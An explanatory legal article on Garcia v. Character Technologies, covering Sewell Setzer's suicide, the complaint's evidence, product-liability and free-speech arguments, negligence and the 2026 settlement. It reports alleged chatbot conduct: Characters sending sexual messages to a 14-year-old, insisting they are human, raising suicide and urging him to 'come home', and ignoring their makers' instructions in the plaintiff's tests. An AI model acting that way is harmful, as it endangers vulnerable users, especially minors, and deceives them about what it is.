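# Garcia v. Character Technologies: Sewell Setzer's death and the October 2024 complaint

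## Sewell Setzer's death, the lawsuit and how it ended

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is an American lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had talked for about ten months with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play celebrities, fictional figures and invented people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, in federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024. She alleged that the app was dangerous by design and caused her son's death. The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, barred every claim, and that the app was not a "product" under product-liability law. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial, so no court decided whether the app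 caused his death.

Most of the public account of those ten months comes from Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), which opened the case and sets out what she intends to prove. Its 93 pages combine copied chat messages with Garcia's memories and her lawyers' inferences, some of which deserve much more trust than others.

### How the app works

Character.AI generates conversation with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of its input. The company supplies some of the app's personas, called Characters, and users make others by filling in a form with a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, an opening greeting, and a longer "definition" that usually holds sample dialogue. Users can make their Characters public but cannot read other people's conversations with them. According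 to Garcia, the greeting is the only line a Character says that its maker wrote. The model generates the rest, using the form as context that it may or may not follow. Testing for the lawsuit in June 2024 included a Character whose definition said she would never agree to tell anyone a story, but the Character produced one immediately when asked for a story about Montana. US law largely shields websites from liability for what their users write, so Garcia's lawyers emphasized that the model writes the dialogue.

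The app looks like an ordinary messaging app. Three dots appear while a reply is coming, and replies can contain hesitations such as "Uhm". The app tells users in small type that everything Characters say is made up. When Sewell used it, Apple's store rated it suitable for children of 12 and over. The rating rose to 17 and over around July 2024, after his death. The company has since stopped users under 18 from holding back-and-forth conversations with Characters, as CNN reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

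### The ten months in the complaint

Garcia alleges that Sewell began using the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He talked with several Characters, including a teacher and at least two that offered therapy or company for lonely people. Most of his conversations were with Characters named after those in the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, including Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. Some conversations were romantic and some were sexual. According to Garcia, he mentioned his age in the chats.

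His parents noticed a change by May or June. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, his self-esteem seemed low, and he quit the school's junior varsity basketball team. By August he had lost interest in his classes and was often tired. In all, the school cited him six times for lateness and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. When his parents took his phone, at night or as a punishment, he searched for it or for an old device to use instead. In late 2023 he started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version of the app, using a cash card meant mostly for snacks from the school vending machines. His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December, diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media.

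On Friday 23 February 2024, Sewell got into trouble for talking back to a teacher. His parents took his phone away, and his mother told him he would not get it back until the school year ended in May. He wrote in his journal that day that it was painful to think about Dany constantly. He seemed to his mother to be coping well over the weekend. She learned only after his death that he had tried to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer. He spent Monday and Tuesday evening with his father, returned to his mother's house on Wednesday 28 February, and found the phone.

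In his last messages, Setzer promised the Daenerys Character that he would come home to it. The reply was a plea to come as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he could come home right now, and the next reply urged him to do so. He died that evening.

### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence is what Sewell and the app wrote at the time, before anyone was considering a lawsuit. Garcia's lawyers recovered chats from the accounts they could identify, printed screenshots of them, and attached the transcript of one conversation with the Daenerys Character as an exhibit. According to a police report, Sewell's final act on the last evening was to log on to the app and write to Dany. These records establish the wording of particular exchanges and the order of events on 28 February. They are incomplete, since Garcia acknowledges that Sewell may have had other usernames.

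In one undated journal entry, Sewell wrote that he could not go a single day without the Character, and that both of them "get really depressed and go crazy" when apart. This almost certainly shows strong attachment, and it suggests that he believed the Character had feelings. Another entry lists things he was grateful for, including his life, not being lonely, and his experiences with Daenerys. Garcia offers this entry as a sign of how real the Character had become to him, but a defence lawyer could have cited it as a sign that the app gave him some comfort.

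Garcia lived with her son, and school and medical records could confirm several of the things she describes (the basketball team, the lateness, the dates of therapy). She saw him change, but she says neither parent understood what the app was, or what he was doing on it, until after he died, so she connected the two in hindsight. In September 2025, while her suit was pending, Garcia (2025) described his last months to the Senate Judiciary Committee as a time of manipulation and sexual grooming by chatbots. That description is a plaintiff's reading of the chats and adds no independent evidence to them.

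The allegations that Garcia's lawyers made "on information and belief" are weaker still. The phrase marks a claim that a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. Much of the story is pleaded this way, including the exact date Sewell first used the app. So is the claim that he used its voice feature, which the lawyers inferred from emails the company sent him in January 2024, although public records suggest that the feature reached all users only in March. The lawyers also alleged on this basis that a Character posing as a licensed therapist gave him mental-health advice and that the company trained its model on his conversations.

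Such labels drop out easily in retelling. Judge Anne Conway summarised the facts of the case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), the ruling on the defendants' attempt to end the case early, and there the date of 14 April 2023 stands without any qualification. She was repeating the plaintiff's allegations, as the law required of her at that stage, and had made no finding about them. (Her summary also puts the last evening in 2025, a slip for 2024.)

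Sewell's therapist, who did not know that he used Character.AI, talked to his parents about dopamine and addiction to social media. Garcia relies several times on the therapist's assessment that "some sort of addiction" lay behind Sewell's decline. The assessment partly supports her, because it shows that a professional saw signs of compulsive use while Sewell was alive. But it cannot link that use to Character.AI, because the therapist never considered the app.

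The sexual messages also raise the question of who wrote them. As Garcia's lawyers understand the app, a user can rewrite a Character's reply after it appears, and the word "edited" then shows beneath it. That label appears under some of the messages in Sewell's chats. The lawyers say they cannot tell whether the original replies were more or less harmful, and that the defendants should have the originals. They also allege, on information and belief, that nobody altered the unmarked messages. The messages marked "edited" are therefore poor evidence of what the model produced. Only the company's stored copies could have settled the matter, and the case ended before any court examined them.

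The chats about suicide also support more than one interpretation. Garcia alleges that the Daenerys Character repeatedly brought up suicide after Sewell first mentioned it. In one conversation, by her account, the Character's messages included a question about whether he had a plan and, when he expressed doubts, a reply that, in effect, doubt was no reason to hold back. In another, from 2023, she says the replies ignored his repeated statements that he wanted to die and turned the exchange sexual.

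Garcia's lawyers included in their amended complaint an exchange, also reproduced in Judge Conway's order, that seems to follow a plea from the Daenerys Character that Sewell not harm himself. Sewell answers "I won't. Just for you, Dany", promises to keep living, and asks the Character not to hurt itself "either". The Character promises this and asks him in return to stay faithful and take no interest in other women. The worst excerpts alone therefore give an incomplete picture, but a fictional lover's demand for loyalty is not the same as directing a child to help.

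### The parties and the eleven counts

Garcia sued for herself and on behalf of her son's estate. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Seattle firm Social Media Victims Law Center, and Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project in Washington signed the complaint on her behalf. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Shazeer and De Freitas were former Google engineers who had returned to Google in August 2024. The complaint also names fifty "Does", placeholders for people whom Garcia might identify later.

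The table lists the eleven counts in the October 2024 complaint. Each count is a separate legal ground for holding someone liable. "All" means Character Technologies, both founders, Google and Alphabet.

| Count | Claim | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| I | Strict liability: failure to warn of a product's dangers | All |
| II | Strict product liability: defective design | Character Technologies, Google and Alphabet |
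| III | Negligence per se: breach of laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors | Character Technologies |
| IV | Negligence: failure to warn | Character Technologies |
| V | Negligence: defective design | Character Technologies |
| VI | Intentional infliction of emotional distress | All |
| VII | Wrongful death, on behalf of the estate | All |
| VIII | Survivor action, for losses arising from Sewell's injury and death | All |
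| IX | Unjust enrichment, through subscription fees and personal data | All |
| X | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, under Florida's consumer-protection law (FDUTPA) | All |
| XI | Loss of a child's companionship | All |

The complaint is not always consistent. Its opening summary includes Google in the claim of negligence per se, but the count itself names only Character Technologies. Garcia's lawyers filed an amended complaint on 9 November 2024, according to Tech Policy Press's case tracker, and the defendants challenged that version. Google objected that five of the eight claims against it treated all the defendants as one. Judge Conway called the amended complaint "not a model of clarity" but thought it clear enough for each defendant to know what it had to answer. By then Garcia had told the court, at a hearing in April 2025, that she wished to drop Alphabet from the case.

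### From the motions to dismiss to the settlement

The defendants began by filing motions to dismiss rather than disputing the facts. The judge therefore had to decide whether the law would give the plaintiff a claim if everything she alleged were true. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that a judge deciding such a motion accepts the factual allegations, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and considers whether they add up to a claim that is "plausible on its face". The judge does not have to accept legal conclusions, such as the assertion that a design is "defective". If the motion succeeds, the claim is dismissed without anyone having weighed evidence. If it fails, the claim may proceed to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A ruling on these motions can therefore settle legal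 questions, such as whether an app can count as a product, but it cannot establish that the app was defective, that the company was careless, or that either had anything to do with Sewell's death.

In an order signed on 20 May 2025 and entered the next day, Judge Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the remaining claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concern defects in the app itself, and declined at that stage to hold that its output is speech. She also allowed the founders to renew, after discovery, their objection that a Florida court had no power over them personally.

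One of the founders asked again in August 2025 to be dismissed from the case, and Garcia opposed the request that December, according to Law360's timeline *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle through mediation, which made the request moot. The settlement covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google, as Duffy reported for CNN. The defendants also settled four other family cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, including the Colorado suit, *Montoya v. Character Technologies*. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists *Montoya* and Garcia's suit among the cases in which families blame the chatbots for a child's suicide. The companies disclosed no terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

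Because the settlement in principle was not yet final, Judge Conway's order of the same day closed the case but let the parties reopen it if the deal fell through, according to Legal Newsline. The deal was still pending in February, when an Orlando law firm asked the court for a share of the proceeds and complained that nobody had told it about the agreement. A former attorney of the firm called its claims baseless, and the judge ordered the firm to produce documents to support them.

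Garcia's side filed a notice on 15 October 2026 dismissing the case with prejudice, meaning that she cannot bring the same claims again, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court dockets (Moen, 2026). The notice cited "receipt of all required court approvals". Moen also cites a filing in the New York case, which describes the agreement there as part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. According to that filing, a California probate court approved the global settlement in July 2026, and a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. Moen counts three other family suits dismissed with prejudice by 25 October, whereas CNN had listed four as settling with Garcia's.

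The day after the referee's approval, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In its 12 October announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it was looking for a buyer and would wind the app down if it received no suitable bid. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", which CBS News quoted in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property, and CNN put the company's assets at between $50 million and $100 million.

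Lawsuits were only one cause of the company's financial trouble. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month as of August, according to its chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Most of its spending went on computing power. In a court filing of 13 October, the company named "potential litigation related liabilities" among the causes of its cash shortage. How the bankruptcy affects any money still owed to the families is not public, and the filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed leave open how the court will treat the lawsuits against the company.

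## Whether the chatbot app is a product, and whether its words are protected speech

Garcia's design defect claim relies on strict product liability, the rule that a manufacturer must pay for harm its defective product causes even if it was not careless. Florida's Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1976, in line with section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of American injury law published by a private institute of judges, professors and lawyers. The plaintiff has to prove the manufacturer's connection to the product, that a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous, and that this danger caused the injury.

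A design defect is a danger in a product's plan, so every copy has it. Florida's standard jury instructions give two tests for such a defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits.

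Garcia did not have to prove that a safer design existed. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*, Justice Pariente (2015) wrote for the Florida Supreme Court that a plaintiff may offer such evidence but need not, and that the manufacturer may argue that no safer design was possible. An appeals court had overturned the verdict for a construction supervisor who developed cancer after breathing asbestos dust. It had applied the newer Third Restatement, which generally requires proof of a "reasonable alternative design". Pariente quoted a warning from Pennsylvania's highest court that this requirement could exempt novel products because no alternative exists yet, a concern that applies to chatbots. She also stressed that manufacturers shape what consumers expect. That would have helped Garcia, who alleges that the company advertised "AIs that feel alive" while its app carried a 12+ rating.

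A Florida appeals court has since qualified *Aubin* for complex medical devices, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) reported. The trial judge in that case had given the jury only the risk-utility test. Character Technologies could have argued that a language model is also too complex to judge by ordinary consumers' expectations. But a parent needs no technical knowledge to expect that an app rated for 12-year-olds will not send sexual messages to a 14-year-old.

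### Product or service

Strict liability applies only to products. Section 402A does not define the word, but its commentary lists cars, water heaters and chairs as examples. Garcia argued that Character.AI is also a product because every copy in the Apple and Google stores is the same, nobody customises it for the buyer, and the company markets it to millions of people. She added that the app has a definite appearance on a phone and responds to physical swipes. She also quoted Shazeer, who told an interviewer in August 2023 that Character Technologies was "a product first company".

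The best of these points are that the app is distributed in uniform copies and mass-marketed, which makes its maker more like a manufacturer than a tutor who serves one pupil at a time. Shazeer's remark proves little, because people in software call almost anything they release a product. The defendants replied that the app is a service, which was a reasonable argument because the language model runs on remote computers and writes a different reply for each user.

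Older cases about games and books also favoured the defendants. In *Watters v. TSR*, a mother blamed the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide and said he could no longer separate its fantasies from reality, an allegation very close to Garcia's. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The plaintiffs in *James v. Meow Media* blamed games, films and internet material for a series of killings. All three product claims failed because courts do not count ideas and words as products, even when the cassette or disc that carries them is one. Tyler Tone (2026) draws the same distinction in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, using a case about two foragers who trusted a mushroom guide and needed liver transplants. A book would be a defective product if its binding exploded, but not because its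 advice was bad.

Courts have divided over whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service, without considering its recommendation algorithms, while a federal judge in the same state allowed product claims over how several platforms functioned. Judge Conway drew on two Florida cases. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver, and the judge treated the app as a product. *T.V. v. Grindr* concerned a dating app that did not check users' ages. Both cases are weak authority because the Lyft ruling came from a state trial court and the Grindr opinion was a recommendation that no judge had adopted when the parties ended the case.

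In a May 2025 order, Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Several of the alleged defects are hard to classify as one or the other.

### Where each alleged defect falls

Many of these defects involve anthropomorphic design, features that make software seem human. In the 1960s, a simple scripted chatbot called ELIZA convinced many people that it was a human psychotherapist. Garcia cites a Google paper on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, in which Shazeer, De Freitas and their colleagues wrote that people bring social expectations to humanlike systems "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". This is good evidence that the founders knew people respond this way, and it suggests that a notice in small type would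 not prevent it. Garcia's further claim that such features add little for the user is weaker, because lifelike dialogue is much of the appeal of a role-playing app.

The missing age check is clearly a matter of the app's design, since an engineer could find and fix it without reading any conversations. The same is true of the typing dots, an animation that appears whatever the reply contains, although it would be hard to show that the dots alone did much harm.

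Filler words such as "Uhm" are harder to classify as design or expression. Judge Conway counted human mannerisms among the design choices, but fillers are words in the reply, and a novelist who gives a nervous character a stutter is making an expressive choice. The best argument for her classification is that the fillers convey no particular idea and that Garcia objects to a style found across the app. It also has not been proven that anyone at the company deliberately programmed them, and a model trained on human dialogue might produce them without instruction.

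Characters that insist they are human are even harder to classify. "I am a real person" is a false statement, but a user who wants to talk with Daenerys Targaryen may not want her to keep saying that she is software. Under consumer-protection law, where a misleading statement about a product matters in itself, Judge Conway relied on Characters' denials that they are software, but she left them out of her product analysis. The denials are things a Character said, so a complaint about the app itself would have to point to something else, such as the lack of a prominent, permanent label identifying Characters as software.

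Garcia also alleged, on information and belief, that minors had no way to exclude sexually explicit content. Judge Conway treated this as a design issue. She was probably right, because a missing setting is a feature of the app, and adding one leaves the choice to the user. Any harm would still have come through the content.

The replies about suicide are the clearest case of expression. Judge Conway listed them, along with the sexual messages, as complaints about content. Garcia tried to connect them to design by alleging that the app's programming keeps users engaged, and that a chatbot may therefore keep returning to suicide after a child has tried to change the subject. To decide whether that is a defect, a jury would have to read the replies and judge whether they were the wrong thing to say. Dobson Santiago (2026) writes in *The Listener's First Amendment* that a chatbot's design and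 its output "are often the same thing".

Judge Conway answered that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning goes too far, since any message on any app reaches the user through some feature of its design. A family sued Netflix, blaming its recommendation algorithm for a girl's suicide after the release of a series that depicted a suicide. The court took nearly the opposite view from Conway's, writing, as Tone recounts, "Without the content, there would be no claim." If courts applied that test strictly, even a claim over a missing age check would fail.

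A more useful question is whether the company could have fixed the problem without deciding which ideas its Characters may express. For example, it could have checked users' ages, added a reporting button, removed the typing dots, or shown a crisis notice whenever a user's message mentioned suicide. But preventing a Character from encouraging suicide would have required restricting what the Character says, however strong the reasons for doing so.

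### The plaintiff's tests

Garcia's lawyers tested the app in June and August 2024, mainly to show that the company, rather than the users who make Characters, controls what the Characters say. In June a tester registered as a 13-year-old and created three Characters with written instructions. One, named Beth Dutton after a character in the television series *Yellowstone*, was instructed never to kiss anyone or be sexual, but she kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Another was instructed never to tell stories, but told one about Montana. The third, Clean Talker, was instructed never to curse, but supplied a list of curse words on request. In a new chat, it hesitated before giving some.

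On 15 August a second tester opened an account with a birth date that made the user exactly 13 that day. The tester spent just under an hour talking with Characters that the app recommended. In one conversation the tester wrote 80 words and the app generated 4,135, many of them sexual. Eight times, the app displayed a pop-up saying that a reply had broken the company's guidelines. Garcia took this as proof that the company could detect such material and let the conversations continue anyway. The pop-ups also show that a filter caught some of the material, so the test is better evidence that the app's protections were inadequate than that it had none.

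These tests show that the app could behave in the ways Garcia described, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it did. The plaintiff's side chose the two testers, and by Garcia's account the tests ran for about two hours in total. The different responses from Clean Talker show how much results can vary from run to run. Both rounds took place after Sewell's death, and Garcia alleges that the company changed its content settings around July 2024, so the August tester may well have used a stricter version than he did. Language models often follow instructions imperfectly, so a Character that ignores its instructions does not prove that the company wanted that result.

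### Safer designs and the company's later changes

Garcia listed seven alternative designs under her strict-liability count:

- an app restricted to adults
- a compulsory subscription, as a way to keep children out
- conspicuous warnings inside the app
- an easy way to report harm
- parental controls
- default settings that protect privacy and young users
- the removal of humanlike features

Garcia also proposed that Characters no longer say "I" or "me", hesitate, express emotion or speak in realistic voices. She asserted that safer designs would add little or nothing to production costs.

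Some of these proposals are much better than others. A compulsory subscription would not have kept Sewell out, because he was already paying for one. Barring Characters from saying "I" would nearly abolish the app, because they could hardly play a role without it. An adults-only rule, parental controls and a reporting button are common in other software and would leave the app intact for adults.

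The company's changes are the best evidence that some of the designs on Garcia's list were feasible. The company announced guardrails for children and suicide-prevention resources on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued and about three months after the store rating rose to 17+, according to the Associated Press report *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025). The company's 2025 ban on open-ended conversations for under-18s is close to the first design on her list.

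A jury might not have heard about these changes, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using improvements made after an injury to prove that a product was defective. A judge may still admit them if the defendant disputes that they were feasible. The rule exists so that companies are not afraid to make their products safer. It is also unclear whether an age limit would have stopped a determined 14-year-old, who could have entered a false birth date.

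### The First Amendment defence

A product claim can still fail if awarding damages would punish protected speech. The US Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that the First Amendment limits private lawsuits, because a court that orders damages exercises state power. The defendants argued that users have a right to receive what Characters say, that the company may assert this right for them, and that the right bars all of Garcia's claims.

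Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. People in court can normally assert only their own rights, but the Supreme Court has often made exceptions for sellers. It let a beer vendor challenge a law that denied beer to young men, and let a lecturer who had given a woman contraceptives defend the rights of unmarried people. The judge considered Character Technologies similarly placed because Garcia's suit threatened to restrict users' access to the app.

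Judge Conway was "not prepared", however, to rule at that early stage that the Characters' output is speech. The defendants had compared Characters to video-game characters and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection, but she thought they had not explained how the comparison worked. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett contrasted an algorithm that carries out a platform's decision to exclude a particular message with an AI tool that itself determines which posts are "hateful", and asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when such a tool is used. Judge Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the AI tool.

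The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that Barrett was addressing a different issue, whether removing or recommending other people's posts expresses a human editor's judgment. Character.AI writes new text, and the right at stake belonged to the people reading it. The objection is strong because once Judge Conway had accepted that the case depended on users' right to receive speech, she needed to explain why it mattered whether a human had chosen the words.

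Dobson Santiago supports the objection with *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which Americans won the right to receive foreign political propaganda without first requesting delivery. They could rely on their own rights as readers, regardless of the rights of the foreign governments sending it. On this view, a court should ask whether the text meant something to its reader.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that chatbot output contains human expression from both developers and users. Developers make expressive choices when they train and adjust a model, it said, and users add their own through what they write. FIRE also cited the Montana story, which Garcia's lawyers had offered to show that the company controls its Characters, as an example of a chatbot communicating ideas.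 This is a difficulty for Garcia, because attributing the words more firmly to the company also makes them look more like the company's own speech.

Garcia's side replied that a chatbot predicts text and has nothing to express. Its outputs "lack the human intention required for expression", according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). Garcia's lawyers overstated Judge Conway's order by presenting this as its conclusion, when she had only declined to rule for the defendants at an early stage. A commentator in Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* approved of Conway's distinction between the app and the "ideas or expressions" within it, but noticed that this wording describes chatbot output as expression, which points against Garcia's argument.

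The critics have the better argument on whether the output is speech. But that does not mean Garcia's claims should have failed. She also argued that the First Amendment would not protect harmful outputs of this kind even if they were speech, as Law360 reported in *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). And a claim about a missing age check does not depend on what any Character said.

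Tone, who works for FIRE, argues that companies facing liability would block whole subjects, because nobody can review every reply in advance. That is a serious concern for medical or legal information. But he also relies on people's ability to weigh and reject what they read, and one of his main precedents concerns "an adult in full possession of all his mental faculties", so the argument is much less persuasive when the reader is 14.

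### The attempted appeal and later cases

Defendants in federal court usually cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss a case until the case is over. A judge may allow an earlier appeal on an important and debatable legal question if the answer could end the case sooner. Character Technologies asked Judge Conway for permission, and FIRE supported the request, arguing that early rulings on new technology can set the law for decades. Two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also supported the request in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

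Judge Conway declined to consider four proposed outside briefs and called them unhelpful, according to Mealey's report *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). In July 2025 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, reasoning that the case would continue even if the defendants won the appeal and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations, as MLex reported in *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). FIRE, by contrast, had described the issue as one of "pure, abstract law". The settlement in January 2026 ended any chance of an appeal in Garcia's case.

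Later chatbot cases have produced mostly procedural rulings. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy put a group of California suits against OpenAI under common management in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs in the twelve suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). That April, a federal judge let another suit against OpenAI continue alongside related state cases, in a ruling on the overlap between them that Daily Journal covered in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI had won a defamation case in Georgia, *Walters v. OpenAI*, two days before Judge Conway's order appeared, but Dobson Santiago notes that the Georgia judge did not decide whether chatbot output is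 speech.

By August 2026 one tracker had counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and Tone was still asking what would happen if courts let the product claims go to trial. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product-liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The act could make a chatbot a product, but developers could still raise the First Amendment against claims based on the chatbot's words.

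## Negligence, missing warnings and responsibility for a suicide

Garcia also sued Character Technologies for negligence. A plaintiff claiming negligence must prove that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury led to losses a court can compensate. A company that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, though it can be under strict liability. But an ordinary negligence claim does not require the app to be a product, so Garcia could still pursue it if an appeals court decided that Character.AI was a service. Strict liability and negligence both require proof of causation, which was probably the hardest part of her case.

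### Duty and the Florida rule on suicide

In Florida, nobody is liable for another person's suicide without a legal duty to that person. In her May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took this rule from earlier appeals-court decisions. The usual exception is for those who take someone into custody. A hospital that admits a patient, for example, has a duty because it can supervise, monitor and restrain the patient.

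Garcia first argued that the company had a special relationship with Sewell. She alleged in her complaint that it took on this relationship by targeting children, and that by charging for the app it owed users the same care a business owes customers on its premises. She later conceded that the defendants had no physical custody or control of Sewell, and relied instead on the company's control over the app. Conway was unpersuaded because Garcia cited no authority for this argument. The company's position was somewhat like a hospital's, since it could monitor conversations that his parents could not see, but it had no power to restrain him. A duty based on monitoring alone might also extend to any service that stores private messages.

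Garcia's other argument relied on *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992). There, a man operating a trenching machine struck a buried electric cable after a power company employee had marked where it was safe to dig. Florida's Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", often called a zone of risk. A later appeals court added that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Law360 reported that Garcia's lawyers argued in March 2025 that the defendants had designed a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would behave as it did with Sewell. Conway accepted this on the facts alleged, reasoning that the defendants knew of the dangers, created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and could control that risk.

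Her discussion is very short, and she did not explain how the zone-of-risk rule fits with the rule on suicide. The best explanation is that the suicide rule protects people who merely fail to prevent a death, while *McCain* applies to people whose own conduct creates the danger. The defendants could still have objected that the foreseeable danger was overuse or distress, not suicide. That objection is weak at this step because *McCain* requires only a general threat of harm to establish a duty, and whether the company could have foreseen this kind of injury is a question of causation.

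### Missing warnings

Garcia claimed failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. A maker is strictly liable if its product lacked an adequate warning of a danger that was known or knowable at the time. It is negligent if it omitted a warning that a reasonable company would have given. The two claims overlap heavily because both depend on what the company could have known.

Garcia argues that the company should have warned both children and their parents by conspicuously recommending the app only for adults. She cites the later change in the store rating as proof that this was feasible. While Sewell was using the app, its 12+ rating suggested to parents that it was suitable for children. Garcia alleges that the rating also let the app past some parental controls. The company could cite its small on-screen disclaimer, which stated only that Characters' statements were made up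 and did not mention dependence or sexual content. A parent who had never opened the app would not have seen it.

A plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. Florida courts reject these claims when the plaintiff did not read the product's warning or already knew of the danger. Garcia stated that if she had known the dangers, she would have kept Sewell off the app and looked for more help. The defendants replied that she had not alleged that she habitually monitored his technology, used parental controls or read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to allege such habits.

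A jury would probably have wanted to hear about those habits anyway. Some of the evidence favours Garcia, who says that Sewell's parents delayed his use of the internet, talked to him about bullying and predatory strangers, and took his phone away more than once. But he was good at getting around them. He once borrowed his mother's computer for schoolwork and used it to open a new email address and a new Character.AI account, so a ban might have failed. Her better argument is that a warning would have told her what to look for, and she could have passed it on to his therapist.

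### Whether text can "simulate" a sexual act

Negligence per se lets a plaintiff show carelessness by proving that the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the victim. Garcia relied on Florida's Computer Pornography and Child Exploitation Prevention Act. Under the part at issue, a person commits lewd or lascivious exhibition by intentionally simulating sexual activity live over the internet, if that person knows or should know that a child under 16 is viewing it. The defendants argued that the complaint described no simulated sexual activity.

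The law probably does not cover text. It refers to an "exhibition" that the victim views on a "computer or television monitor", which describes a person in front of a camera much better than a chat. Florida courts also read criminal laws narrowly, in favour of the accused. There is still a reasonable case for including text, because in a role-playing chat the model narrates an act as if it were happening and the child takes part, which makes the chat more like a live performance than a chapter in a novel.

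Garcia would also have had difficulty proving intent. Because a language model is not a person who can commit a crime, she would have had to show that the company itself intended the simulation. She alleged that it knowingly designed a sexualised product, but that is hard to prove from chats alone. The age requirement would have been easier to meet, since the company rated the app as suitable for 12-year-olds and Sewell mentioned his age in his chats.

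Conway did not decide these questions. She found that both sides had offered only "conclusory statements" about whether the chats simulated sexual activity, and she let the claim stand. Her order is therefore weak authority for the idea that a chatbot's text can break this law. Even if Garcia had won on this point, she would still have had to prove that the sexual messages in particular contributed to her son's death.

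### What Garcia would have had to prove about causation

The company denied responsibility for the death, according to ClickOrlando's *Artificial intelligence company seeks dismissal of lawsuit over 14-year-old's suicide* (2025). But the case ended before the company had to give its own account of the cause, so the rival explanations below are ones a defence could have raised.

Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a defendant's carelessness is a legal cause of a death if it contributed substantially to the death and the death would not have occurred without it. It need not be the only cause, so Garcia did not have to show that Sewell had no other troubles. The law also requires proximate cause, a connection close enough to justify holding the defendant responsible. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which breaks that connection unless the defendant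 could have foreseen the suicide.

Garcia's complaint relies on the same three facts in count after count: Sewell's rapid decline after he began using the app, his therapist's view that some sort of addiction was causing it, and Sewell's last conversation.

The decline is the broadest of these, and Garcia suggested some ways the app could have caused it. She alleged that heavy use deprived Sewell of sleep, which worsened his depression and his schoolwork, and that he felt guilty about hiding the app from his parents. His grades fell, and his parents hired a tutor and a therapist, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The timing fits her account, but it would also fit a boy who became depressed for other reasons and turned to chatbots for company. These explanations can both be partly true, because a lonely child who is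 getting worse may use an app more, which may then worsen his condition further.

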